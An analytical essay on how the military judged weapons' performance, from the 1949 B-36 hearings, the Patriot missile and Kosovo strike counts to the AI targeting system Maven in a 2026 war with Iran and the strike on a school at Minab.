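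At Key West the chiefs agreed that strategic bombing belonged to the Air Force. The Navy could develop the weapons it needed for its own work, but not a strategic air force. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *Key West Agreement* records that the Air Force also became responsible for the air defense of the United States. Strategic bombing and air defense were the two main tasks that the Pacific summary had proposed for its "third establishment."

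The agreement left open how much the Navy could help with strategic bombing. If carrier planes could take part, the Navy could ask for aircraft and ships suited to it. At a second meeting, in Newport, Rhode Island, that August, the chiefs gave the Air Force the right to determine what strategic bombing required, but told it to consider what naval forces could contribute. They also had the head of the organization that handled atomic weapons report temporarily to Vandenberg, which in effect gave the Air Force operational control of the bomb.

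### The B-36 hearings

The argument reopened over money when Truman held defense spending in the 1950 budget to about $14 billion and split it almost equally among the services. This left the Air Force with 48 groups instead of 70. In the spring of 1949 Louis Johnson, who had just replaced Forrestal, canceled the aircraft carrier *United States*. The Navy had counted on the ship, which Air Force leaders saw as the start of a rival strategic air force. Naval officers responded by attacking the B-36, the Air Force's new intercontinental bomber.

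The House Armed Services Committee, under Carl Vinson, first investigated an anonymous document alleging corruption in the bomber's purchase. The committee found that a civilian official in the Navy Department had written it and found no evidence for the charges. In October the committee turned to strategy, and naval officers used the Survey to argue that the Air Force had drawn the wrong lessons from the war.

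Admiral Arthur Radford, who organized the Navy's case, said that neither the B-36 nor the atomic bomb was a precision weapon, so the Air Force would have to attack whole cities. He read the Survey as showing that such attacks had not worked in the Second World War. Admiral William Blandy added that killing large numbers of civilians had not broken the will of the people to resist. Both men accepted that bombing could succeed against the right targets. Ofstie named oil and transportation, which the Survey had judged the two great successes of the bombing in Germany, as the first targets in a war with the Soviet Union. He thought the Navy should have the primary role in attacking them.

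This was a fair reading of the Survey's division studies on the German cities. But raids with ordinary bombs, sometimes months apart, are a poor guide to what dozens of atomic bombs would do in a few days. In May 1949, a committee of Army, Navy and Air Force officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated for the Joint Chiefs what an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would do. Assuming that every bomber got through, they expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. They also thought it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. The estimate supported the Navy's doubts about morale better than the Survey did, but it also supported the Air Force's claim that its bombers could do enormous damage.

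Some of the Navy's other uses of the Survey were much worse. Commander Eugene Tatom told the committee that a person standing in the open at one end of a runway at Washington National Airport could escape serious injury from an atomic bomb exploding at the other end. When pressed for evidence, he read from the Survey's medical report on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which found that the effects of radiation and flash burns fell off greatly beyond 6,500 feet. He had picked out only those injuries, and another Survey report described the general destruction that made his claim absurd.

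The Air Force's witnesses spent more effort disputing the Navy's use of the Survey than using it themselves. Vandenberg complained of attempts to discredit strategic bombing with excerpts taken out of context. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, produced a letter in which D'Olier said that "The Strategic Bombing Myth," an anonymous paper then circulating among congressmen and newspapers, grossly misstated the Survey's conclusions. Gentile observes that air power's defenders looked for those conclusions in the chairman's summaries and often accused opponents of misusing the Survey when they quoted its supporting studies. The accusation was fair in Tatom's case but much less so in Radford's, since the summaries were supposed to rest on those studies.

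Naval officers also called the bombing of cities immoral. Ofstie told the committee that it was contrary to American ideals, but in a classified memorandum about a year earlier he had favored using atomic bombs on Moscow and other major Soviet cities. Gentile concludes that the Navy's moral argument was a budget tactic. Ofstie's record supports that conclusion but does not prove that every admiral who made the argument was insincere.

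The Army's support gave the Air Force more powerful allies than the Navy had, as it had in 1945. General Omar Bradley, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the B-36 and accused the Navy of "open rebellion against the civilian control." He told the committee that the chiefs had given first priority to the Air Force's atomic bombers because the United States could not hope to match the Soviet Union's ground forces.

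## Other weapons judged after their wars

Airmen turned a wartime arrangement into a permanent service in 1947, but tank officers had tried and failed to keep their own wartime arrangement after the First World War. The Army had created its Tank Corps in the winter of 1917–18, under Brigadier General Samuel Rockenbach, and its light tanks first went into battle in September 1918. The war ended two months later, so there was little combat experience by which to judge the corps.

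### The Tank Corps loses its place

In 1919 General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, had boards of senior officers draw lessons from the war. The boards saw the tank as a machine that went forward with the infantry, flattened barbed wire and dealt with strongpoints. Most other armies had come to the same view, which fairly described what tanks had done. According to the magazine Army Aviation, the tanks of 1918 were unreliable and so slow across shell craters that soldiers on foot sometimes outpaced them.

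Pershing told Congress that tanks should remain a supporting arm of the infantry. Congress was looking for savings, and the National Defense Act of 1920 abolished the Tank Corps and gave its tanks to the infantry. Political support mattered as well as the battlefield record. The same act kept the Chemical Warfare Service, which had also been created during the war. The Army's chief of staff had wanted to break it up, but it had supporters in Congress and the chemical industry.

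The boards were mostly right about the tanks they had seen, but Congress wrote a judgment about the engines and tracks of 1918 into a law that stayed in force while tanks improved. Orvil Anderson's remark that nobody can solve a war by past examples was self-serving when he made it about bombers, but it applies well to tanks.

The law also made better evidence harder to get. Dwight Eisenhower, who had run a tank training camp in Pennsylvania during the war, argued in a 1920 article for faster tanks that could do more than accompany infantry. He later recalled that the chief of infantry warned him to keep such ideas to himself or face a court-martial. After German armored divisions overran France in 1940, the War Department set up an Armored Force, but it had to call it a "service test" because the 1920 law still barred a tank branch.

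Critics of the Survey worried that the weapon's operator had too much say in the assessment, but the Tank Corps had too little say in its own. Officers from the older branches judged the corps, and one of those branches took over its tanks.

### Scoring the Patriot

In January and February 1991, Iraq fired about 81 modified Scuds, which are Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The US Army defended both countries with the Patriot, Raytheon's antiaircraft missile, which the Army and the company had adapted to also stop ballistic missiles. Television viewers watched Patriots climb and explode in the night sky, and officials told them the system was working almost perfectly.

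On February 15 President George H. W. Bush visited the Raytheon plant and said, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) contrasted this boast with the much lower figures that the Army and Raytheon gave over the next nineteen months. The figures fell most around a congressional hearing on April 7, 1992, where analysts from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, testified. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* summarizes the hearing.

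| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | Patriots "intercepted" 41 of 42 Scuds |
| December 1991 | The Army | Patriots "successfully engaged" over 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and over 50 percent in Israel |
| April 1992 | The Army, revised | Patriots hit 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel; the Army had high confidence that they destroyed 25 percent of the warheads |
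| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements |

Officials were also changing what they counted. A Patriot can "intercept" a Scud by exploding near it, and it can hit a Scud without destroying the warhead, which is the main danger to people on the ground.

### Why a near miss is hard to score

The Patriot of 1991 did not have to collide with its target. It exploded close by and threw out fragments, which Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared to the pellets from a shotgun. The fragments spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so roughly:

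chance of hitting the target ∝ 1 / (miss distance)²

A Patriot that burst 30 meters from a Scud was one-ninth as likely to damage it as one that burst 10 meters away, and one that burst 100 meters away was one-hundredth as likely.

Patriot crews could not see how close their missiles came to the targets. Their computer recorded a "probable kill" when a missile detonated near the target's calculated position. The Army told the committee's investigators that a Patriot had to explode within a few meters of a warhead to have a high probability of destroying it. But the computer would still record a probable kill if the fuse went off at up to six times that distance.

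Iraq's modified Scuds were badly built and broke up as they fell, leaving the warhead among fuel tanks and other debris, so the Patriot's computer could choose the wrong object. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the Army had launched at least 45 percent of its 158 Patriots at debris or false targets.

Investigators could look for damage on the ground instead. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, Steven Hildreth (1992) of the Congressional Research Service examined how the Army did this. He explained that the Army awarded a "warhead kill" if the Patriot had exploded, burned or disabled the Scud's warhead, and a "mission kill" if it had diverted the Scud and the defended area suffered no significant damage. The Army usually took the absence of reported damage as proof that the warhead had not gone off.

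That is reasonable in a crowded suburb. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, made the best case for it at the hearing. He said a Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, and more than 30 Scuds had fallen in the inhabited areas of each country without catastrophic damage. He argued that something must have been preventing such damage.

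But a Scud could fail to do damage for reasons other than the Patriot. Many of the Scuds that the Army counted as kills came down in desert, sea or thinly populated country. Witnesses told Hildreth that some warheads contained only concrete. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds. If, for illustration, 30 percent of Scuds would have done no damage anyway, Patriots that never hit one could still have been credited with a 30 percent success rate. The Survey's analysts had dealt with a similar problem in Germany by comparing raided plants with unraided ones, and Hildreth suggested that the Army look at how often Scuds had failed to explode in the Iran-Iraq War.

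### The Army's evidence and Postol's

The Army's evaluation team consisted of nine officials from the Patriot program office and related Army offices, plus people from Raytheon. The Army also paid Raytheon $520,000 to analyze the missile's performance. GAO's Richard Davis reviewed the two documents the team had mainly relied on and told the hearing that they did not support the team's conclusions.

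One record of the Patriot missile's performance in the Gulf War was a spreadsheet that an Army office filled in from telephone calls during the war. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992) reported several cases in which Patriot crews had claimed to destroy more warheads than there were incoming missiles. The officer who made the spreadsheet was not surprised to hear that it had gaps. He had made it to keep himself and his colleagues up to date, and never meant anyone to use it as an analysis.

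The other document was a draft study of damage on the ground in Saudi Arabia. It relied on one engineer, who spent 5 days there in February 1991 and 19 in March. The engineer reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when soldiers had often filled the crater and removed the debris. The draft covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements, and one photograph that supposedly showed a disabled warhead actually showed a fuel tank.

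This suggests that the Army could not know how well it had done against the Scuds, not that it had lost. Hildreth found just one claimed warhead kill with credible data at every step, from the Scud's launch to the damage on the ground. According to the defense analyst Reuven Pedatzur, Israeli officers also credited the Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps partly damaging two others. The Israelis used a stricter standard than the Army, counting any explosion on the ground as a failure.

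Postol used videotapes instead of the Army's records. He collected more than 140, mostly from television crews, and found 31 attempted interceptions that he could observe. He judged 24 of them clear misses. In the other seven the fireball hid the target, and he thought that two or possibly three of these were hits, though he saw no sign that any warhead had been destroyed.

Postol's critics objected that television cameras are too slow to show whether a Patriot hit a Scud. Peter Zimmerman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calculated that a Scud traveled 35 meters between video frames, so even a perfect interception would look like a late explosion behind the target. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) lists further problems. A single camera gives no depth, and the networks might have spliced together film of different engagements. Postol put the Patriot's fireball at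 more than 100 meters across, but a test photograph showed a burst of about ten meters. GAO's experts concluded that nobody could rely on the tapes to count hits or misses.

The frame-rate objection is strong against a claimed miss of 40 meters but weak against a miss of several hundred meters. Postol testified that all but two to four of about 25 attempts missed by that larger distance. The objections about splicing and scale are harder to dismiss. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos, and some of the experts it consulted came from the Army and industry.

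The American Physical Society later set up a panel to review the dispute. *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and the video analysis. Stein and Kantelis, both of Raytheon, and Zimmerman (1999) disputed this in a reply in the same journal, so experts still disagreed about how to read the tapes eight years after the war.

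GAO sorted the engagements in which the Army was confident of a kill by the quality of the evidence, without choosing between the two sides' overall scores. Its *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence for about 9 percent of all engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, or radar data showing that the Scud had slowed sharply amid debris. Another 16 percent had weaker support, such as radar tracks showing that a Patriot had come close. Together these make up the 25 percent of engagements in which the Army was confident of a kill. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* put the number of threatening Scuds at 47, and 9 percent of 47 is about four.

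Good evidence of success survived for 9 percent of the Patriot's engagements. That figure is sometimes mistakenly quoted as the Patriot's success rate, but the true rate could be higher. The Army had made this uncertainty worse. Patriots had no built-in recorder. Israeli commanders used portable ones, but American commanders declined to because they feared the recorders would unexpectedly shut the system down, an understandable worry when Scuds could arrive at any hour.

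The Israeli recordings also revealed a timing fault in the Patriot, which GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992) explains. The computer lost a little precision when it converted its running time into the form it needed to predict a Scud's path. The error grew while the system stayed on, shifting the area the radar searched by about 7 meters an hour. After roughly 20 hours, the radar would be searching in the wrong place.

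The Israeli data reached the Patriot program office on February 11, and programmers corrected the fault within days. On February 21 the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Four days later, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours and was searching 687 meters from the correct position. It never fired at the Scud that hit an Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The new software arrived the next day. A success rate based only on the Scuds that Patriots engaged leaves out this attack, the system's worst failure of the war.

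### Two verdicts on the air war of 1991

The bombing of Iraq seemed an even clearer success than the Patriot. Coalition aircraft attacked for more than five weeks, and a ground offensive then defeated the Iraqi army in Kuwait in only four days. Before the first raid, Colonel John Warden, who had led the early planning of the air campaign, proposed an independent survey of the bombing, modeled on the Strategic Bombing Survey of the 1940s.

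Other senior airmen wanted to keep the evaluation under the Air Force's vice chief of staff. Gentile recounts that Air Force Secretary Donald Rice feared this would produce "pabulum" and that even a hint of manipulated findings would destroy the evaluation's value. In July 1991 Rice asked Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, to direct what became the Gulf War Air Power Survey. Cohen apparently obtained a promise that Air Force agencies would not review his reports.

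This staff was less independent than D'Olier's, judging by its members' careers. Barry Watts, who led the work on the effects of bombing, had flown 158 combat missions in Southeast Asia. Thomas Keaney, the main author of the summary, had been a B-52 pilot. The executive director, a serving officer, had been Warden's deputy on the air campaign plan. But most of the people in charge also had doctorates in history or political science, and they footnoted their sources so that readers could trace their claims. Cohen said he could "smell" doctrine when one officer argued in a review session that air power had replaced ground forces in deciding the battle.

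The staff had worse access to the enemy than D'Olier's teams had. The coalition did not occupy Iraq, so they could not walk through bombed plants or question Saddam Hussein's ministers. Satellite pictures and reports from United Nations weapons inspectors supplied some of the missing information. Later inspections suggested the bombing had done less to Iraq's Scuds than airmen had expected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*.

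The lack of evidence made Watts and Keaney careful about counterfactuals. Paul Nitze, who had said publicly when Japan would have surrendered, now chaired the committee that reviewed their work. Another member, the historian Richard Kohn, warned them against "what if" questions. They concluded that how long Iraqi troops might have held out without a ground attack was speculation. They also rejected the popular view that radar-evading stealth aircraft and guided bombs had revolutionized war, and found limits to strategic attack that went back at least to the Second World War. Williamson Murray, who wrote the volume on operations, thought that the bombing had destroyed whatever will the Iraqis had to fight on the ground, but that it had worked only because the coalition had almost unlimited time and aircraft.

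The Air Force's chief historian, Richard Hallion, urged officials to reconsider releasing the reports, and some survey staff felt pressure to soften their criticism. Gentile concludes that the survey nevertheless kept its independence. His judgment calls for a little caution, since he thanks Cohen, Watts and two other former members for commenting on his chapter about them, but the published conclusions are plainly not what Warden had hoped for.

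GAO's investigation was narrower and more hostile. Cohen's staff had studied the campaign as a whole, while GAO checked what the Pentagon and manufacturers had said about particular weapons. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims about the F-117 stealth fighter, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs were "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data, or unverifiable." GAO had issued a short summary in 1996, but most of the evidence was not public until the Pentagon declassified about 85 percent of the full report.

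The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State, reported that the Pentagon had said laser-guided bombs from the F-117 hit their targets 80 percent of the time, but GAO could not corroborate a third of those hits. Without those hits, the rate falls to about 53 percent, though they may have been real. The newspaper also reported that manufacturers and officers had spoken of one bomb per target, but targets such as bridges had taken four to ten laser-guided bombs.

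Guided bombs still compared well with unguided bombs by the weight dropped for each target destroyed. According to the full GAO report, the average across twelve kinds of target ranged from 0.8 to 43.9 tons for guided bombs and from 6.7 to 152.6 tons for unguided bombs. Guided bombs cost far more per ton, however, and when aircraft had dropped both kinds on a target, the figures do not show which bombs destroyed it.

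The F-117's record was harder to compare with those of other aircraft. The Air Force's favorite example was the nuclear research center near Baghdad, which GAO examines in an appendix. On the third day of the war, 56 F-16s attacked the center in daylight with unguided bombs and failed. F-117s then attacked it at night with guided bombs, and the Air Force called the result a major success. Even if it was, the two raids differed in aircraft, bomb and time of day, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from stealth. It is also unclear how much stealth contributed to the F-117's low losses, because the F-117 flew only at night and the aircraft that suffered damage had been flying by day.

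Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* found it "difficult to imagine worse military advice" than GAO's 1996 summary. The magazine objected above all to the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had performed no better than older and cheaper systems. GAO had made the more careful claim that the data did not support claims for guided weapons "without qualification," and that the evidence from this war did not justify calling expensive aircraft generally more capable. But critics could fairly reply that the messy wartime data also did not prove that the cheaper aircraft would have done as well against the same targets.

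An agency working for Congress and a survey commissioned by the Air Force used different methods but reached compatible conclusions about the new weapons, and both rejected the strongest claims about them. For a reader in 1997, this agreement was stronger evidence than either report alone.

### How many tanks in Kosovo?

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force President Slobodan Milosevic's troops out of Kosovo. Defense Secretary William Cohen claimed that the bombing had destroyed more than half of the Serbian artillery there and a third of the armored vehicles. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put the losses at about 120 tanks, 220 armored personnel carriers and up to 450 guns and mortars, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing*.

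The Serbian ground commander claimed to have lost only 13 tanks. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, publicly dismissed this as disinformation, but his staff privately told him it might be true. At the end of June Clark sent about 30 experts, most of them from the US Air Force, to search Kosovo. "The Kosovo Cover-Up," a Newsweek story, revealed what they had found in May 2000.

The team searched for weeks on foot and by helicopter. It could verify the destruction of 14 tanks, 18 personnel carriers and 20 artillery pieces, according to The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reported that the team found evidence for 58 of the 744 strikes NATO had listed as confirmed.

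The Air Force denied a cover-up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) explained that Newsweek had obtained a working draft of one part of the study, by a team assigned to examine the effects of munitions on whatever Serbian equipment it could find. The magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* quotes Brigadier General John Corley, who led the wider assessment, as saying he knew of "absolutely no report, no study that has been suppressed." Corley's team had combined the ground search with cockpit video, reconnaissance pictures and interviews, and counted 93 tanks.

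Most of these figures can be true at once, because they answer different questions:

| What the figure counts | Tanks |
|---|---|
| Losses admitted by the Serbian commander | 13 |
| Destroyed tanks verified by the ground team | 14 |
| Successful strikes in the Air Force's final count | 93 |
| Pilots' claims that US European Command's Joint Analysis Center found plausible | 110 |
| Pilots' claims that the US Air Force in Europe found plausible | 124 |
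| Hits claimed by pilots | 181 |

The last three figures come from a critic's letter printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine (2000). The critic also claimed that Corley's team could at first support a count of only 77 tanks, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes it had originally logged as repeat hits on the same vehicles.

Fourteen is best read as a minimum, because the Serbs had time to tow damaged tanks away before the team arrived weeks later. But they had also built many decoys, and a burning decoy looks much like a burning tank from above 10,000 feet, where NATO aircraft usually flew to avoid ground fire. Video and pilots' memories can't correct for that, since both come from the same height. The Serbian commander had reason to understate his losses, yet his figure is almost the same as the number the Air Force's experts could verify on the ground. This suggests that the true number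 was nearer to 14 than to 120, though it doesn't rule out something in between. German ministry records had helped settle similar disputes after 1945, but Milosevic was still in power and was not opening his files.

Even a perfect count of the vehicles destroyed in Kosovo would not explain why Milosevic gave in. Gentile lists other possible reasons, including the damage to Serbia's power and transport systems, hardship in the cities, the threat of a NATO invasion and the loss of Russian support. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, had wanted to strike Belgrade hard on the first night instead of hunting vehicles in Kosovo. The low count embarrassed the Pentagon but gave some support to Short's argument.

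### The wars without a survey

The Air Force did not commission a survey like D'Olier's for Korea or Vietnam, which left some large claims about bombing untested. After Korea, Air Force staff officers thought a survey unnecessary because most of the bombing had been what they called "tactical interdiction," attacks on the movement of troops and supplies. That is an odd reason, because a government whose bombing is mostly tactical presumably needs to know whether tactical bombing works.

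The gap in assessment after Vietnam did more harm. From 1965 to 1968 the Air Force had bombed North Vietnam with increasing force, under tight political limits, without achieving its aims. In 1972 two heavier campaigns, Linebacker I and II, halted a North Vietnamese offensive and preceded a cease-fire. Many airmen concluded that heavy bombing had ended the war and could have done so years earlier. Richard Nixon claimed on television in 1988 that such raids in 1969 would have ended the war that year.

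Gentile calls this an unhealthy myth. By 1972 the North was fighting a conventional war that needed fuel, vehicles and supplies from the rear, which gave bombers targets. During the earlier campaign, communist forces in the South had relied much less on the North's war-making capacity. Historians have also made this argument, notably Mark Clodfelter in *The Limits of Air Power*, but his book appeared in 1989, sixteen years after the cease-fire. An official survey in 1973 would have had little access to Hanoi's records and might have reached the wrong answer, but it would at least have forced the Air Force to defend the belief while its officers were still basing their plans on it.

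### From a lower score to a smaller role

The Patriot's critics changed the verdict more than anyone else in these cases. It helped that the Army had committed itself to percentages, which outsiders could check, and had named the documents behind them. Congressional staff could demand those documents even though most were classified. When GAO compared the spreadsheet with the notes from the telephone calls, the Army dropped the spreadsheet. The Army's own paperwork did more to discredit its numbers than Postol's videos, which got the public's attention.

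The Kosovo assessment went differently. The ground team had better evidence than Postol, but it worked for the command whose claims it was testing. The public learned the team's count only through a leak, and the Air Force kept its figure of 93.

By the time Congress heard the Patriot evidence, officials had been citing the missile's apparent success for a year to justify funding for upgrades and for missile defense in general. The lower score did not reverse this. By the mid-1990s the Army had 54 Patriot batteries and planned to spend $2.3 billion producing a new interceptor, according to GAO. The new missile was designed to collide with its target instead of exploding nearby. Engineers chose this approach because a collision is more likely to destroy a warhead. It should also leave less room for argument over what counts as a hit. The Army deployed Patriots against Iraq again in 2003, but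 the Arms Control Association noted that Iraq fired no Scuds, so the war provided no new test against them.

Guided bombs also kept growing in importance. GAO had questioned the military's increasing reliance on them, partly because cloud, smoke and humidity interfered with their sensors. After Kosovo, the Department of Defense put $1.2 billion of its fiscal year 2000 budget into more precision munitions, including about 11,000 kits that steer ordinary bombs by satellite and so work through cloud. The kits addressed one of the weaknesses GAO had found, though the services had started developing them well before its report.

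A poor score can support spending more on a weapon as well as spending less. If Patriots stopped few Scuds in 1991, a general can reasonably argue that the country needs a better interceptor, because the missiles it must stop still exist. No other American system was ready to take over the job. The tanks of 1920 were in a weaker position, since the infantry was willing to take them over and Congress could save money by allowing it. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but in these, a weapon's role depended more on whether a rival had a claim to its job than on how accurate its score was.

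## What is known about AI's performance in the 2026 Iran war

The Army rated the Patriot's performance in percentages, which outsiders could test. For Palantir's Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran, officials have mostly given totals, such as how many targets the military struck and how many people used the software. Even if accurate, these totals don't show whether the software did its job well.

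### From sensor data to the next target list

Much of the public account of Maven comes from the people who run it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described it on March 12 at a conference held by Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, combines his description with other reporting. In outline, the system works like this:

1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other intelligence, and merges them into one picture of the battlefield.
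2. Computer vision, meaning software trained to recognize objects in images, picks out things such as vehicles.
3. Users ask for targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and the system ranks them by strategic importance.
4. For a given target, Maven identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack and suggests a plan, including the direction of attack and the munitions.
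5. A commander selects the target and the strike package on a screen. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike.
6. After the strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list, all within minutes.

In the 1940s, one office interpreted the photographs of a bombed plant and another recommended the next targets, so people had time to object between the two steps. With Maven, a mistaken damage report can affect the next target list almost immediately.

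Since late 2024 Maven had also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Accounts of what Claude did in the war differ. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a November 2026 analysis by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, calls it an additional "reasoning layer" within Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits it with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. An assessor would need to know which role Claude had.

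The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and brought in OpenAI and other companies. Findings about Maven as it was in February 2026 may therefore not hold for the version used in the next war.

### The totals and who issued them

The most quoted figure comes from the White House, which announced on April 8 that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Stanley has since used the number in at least two public talks. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quotes him as saying "targets" but uses "airstrikes" in its own summary. A single target can take several bombs, as bridges did in the 1991 Gulf War, so 13,000 targets could mean many more than 13,000 strikes.

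The figure for the first day is less certain. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, writes that the joint US-Israeli attack struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Brennan, citing press reports, attributes the same number to US forces alone. The Decoder's figure of 1,000 counts targets that Claude suggested, which may differ from those that were struck.

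Even if US forces did hit 1,000 targets that day, this is weak evidence of how fast AI works, because planners could have prepared much of the first day's target list in advance. The administration had spent weeks planning the war, according to a letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

Other figures measure how much people used Maven, but not whether its answers were right. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use rose 89 percent from one month to the next and unclassified use rose 38 percent. Peak daily use rose 4,425 percent when measured in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. At one point it reached about 20 billion tokens a day, which is as much as 80,000 heavy users of commercial AI would use, based on Breaking Defense's estimate of use per person. If that was the new peak, the old one was about 440 million.

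The main claims fall at different points on the scale of damage, effect and contribution:

| Claim | Who made it | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 users in January 2026, over 100,000 by September | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official | Below damage: how many people used Maven |
| About 20 billion tokens in a day | A Pentagon spokesperson | Below damage: how much they used it |
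| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Press reports | At most damage |
| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | The White House, then Stanley | At most damage |
| Threat intelligence reaches cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes | Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command | Speed, with a possible effect on US losses |
| US forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command | Effect and contribution |

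The target counts are an upper limit on the damage, because a bomb can hit a target without destroying it, and the target may be a decoy or the wrong building. The White House said 1,450 of the 13,000 targets were in Iran's industrial base. As with the Schweinfurt raids, assessing the effect of those strikes requires knowing what Iran could no longer make, which can't be determined from a count of targets.

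The counts also lack a baseline. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, but to credit Maven with any share of them, an assessor would need to know how many the same forces could have struck without it. Stanley says commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" to do what Maven does in one, so Maven plausibly sped up their work a good deal. Conley's claim is more useful because it compares two speeds, and someone could check whether crews who got the faster warnings were hit less often. Conley is also an operator, so the claim needs that check.

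### A war without a clear result

Cooper is the only official in the table who makes a claim about what the campaign achieved. He said it had degraded Iran's ability "to project power outside its borders." O'Connor reported in late November, nearly nine months after the war began, that Iran was still striking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively under blockade. These attacks make the achievement look much smaller than the target count suggests, though they don't refute Cooper, because a degraded force could still carry them out.

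The attack on Iran's leadership shows the same gap between damage and effect. The opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who was presumably near the top of any ranking of targets by importance. The war continued, and his son now leads the country.

O'Connor writes that by July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted." If the US had hit nearly everything on the list and Iran was still fighting, finding targets faster was probably not what the campaign most needed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory."

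Others have given broader verdicts on the war. In June, Turse (2026) argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. Arquilla (2026) concluded in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power had failed again, even with help from AI. Stewart (2026) reported in *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the war "courageous and historic" in a video message on November 5, two days after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

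None of these is really an assessment of Maven. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed their tasks as programmed, which could be true even if bombing was never going to make Iran give in. If Iran had given in that April, officials would surely have cited the same 13,000 targets as proof that AI had won the war, but the evidence for Maven's contribution would have been no better than it is now.

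### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighboring pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, a fence went up between 2013 and 2016 to separate the two. The watchtowers came down, and the building gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. By February 2026, publicly available satellite images showed that it had become a school.

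The US military's target database did not reflect changes to the site that an analyst had noticed in 2019, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarized by The Decoder. The analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody corrected the entry. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that the building was still coded as military when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed the target to Central Command.

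The Pentagon's target-development platform carried warnings that the intelligence on some targets was years out of date. Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings for "expediency," according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military also has an optional process for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it before the Minab school strike.

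Sources disagree about how far AI was to blame. Officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and spoke of "human error in wartime." But Klare also describes a preliminary finding by Central Command that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. O'Connor cites media reports that blame over-reliance on AI along with the old intelligence and the ignored warnings.

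These accounts are compatible. AI almost certainly didn't create the wrong label, which came from a database older than Maven. It is still unclear whether Maven made the error harder to catch, by moving the site up a list or by producing more targets than people could properly check. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error."

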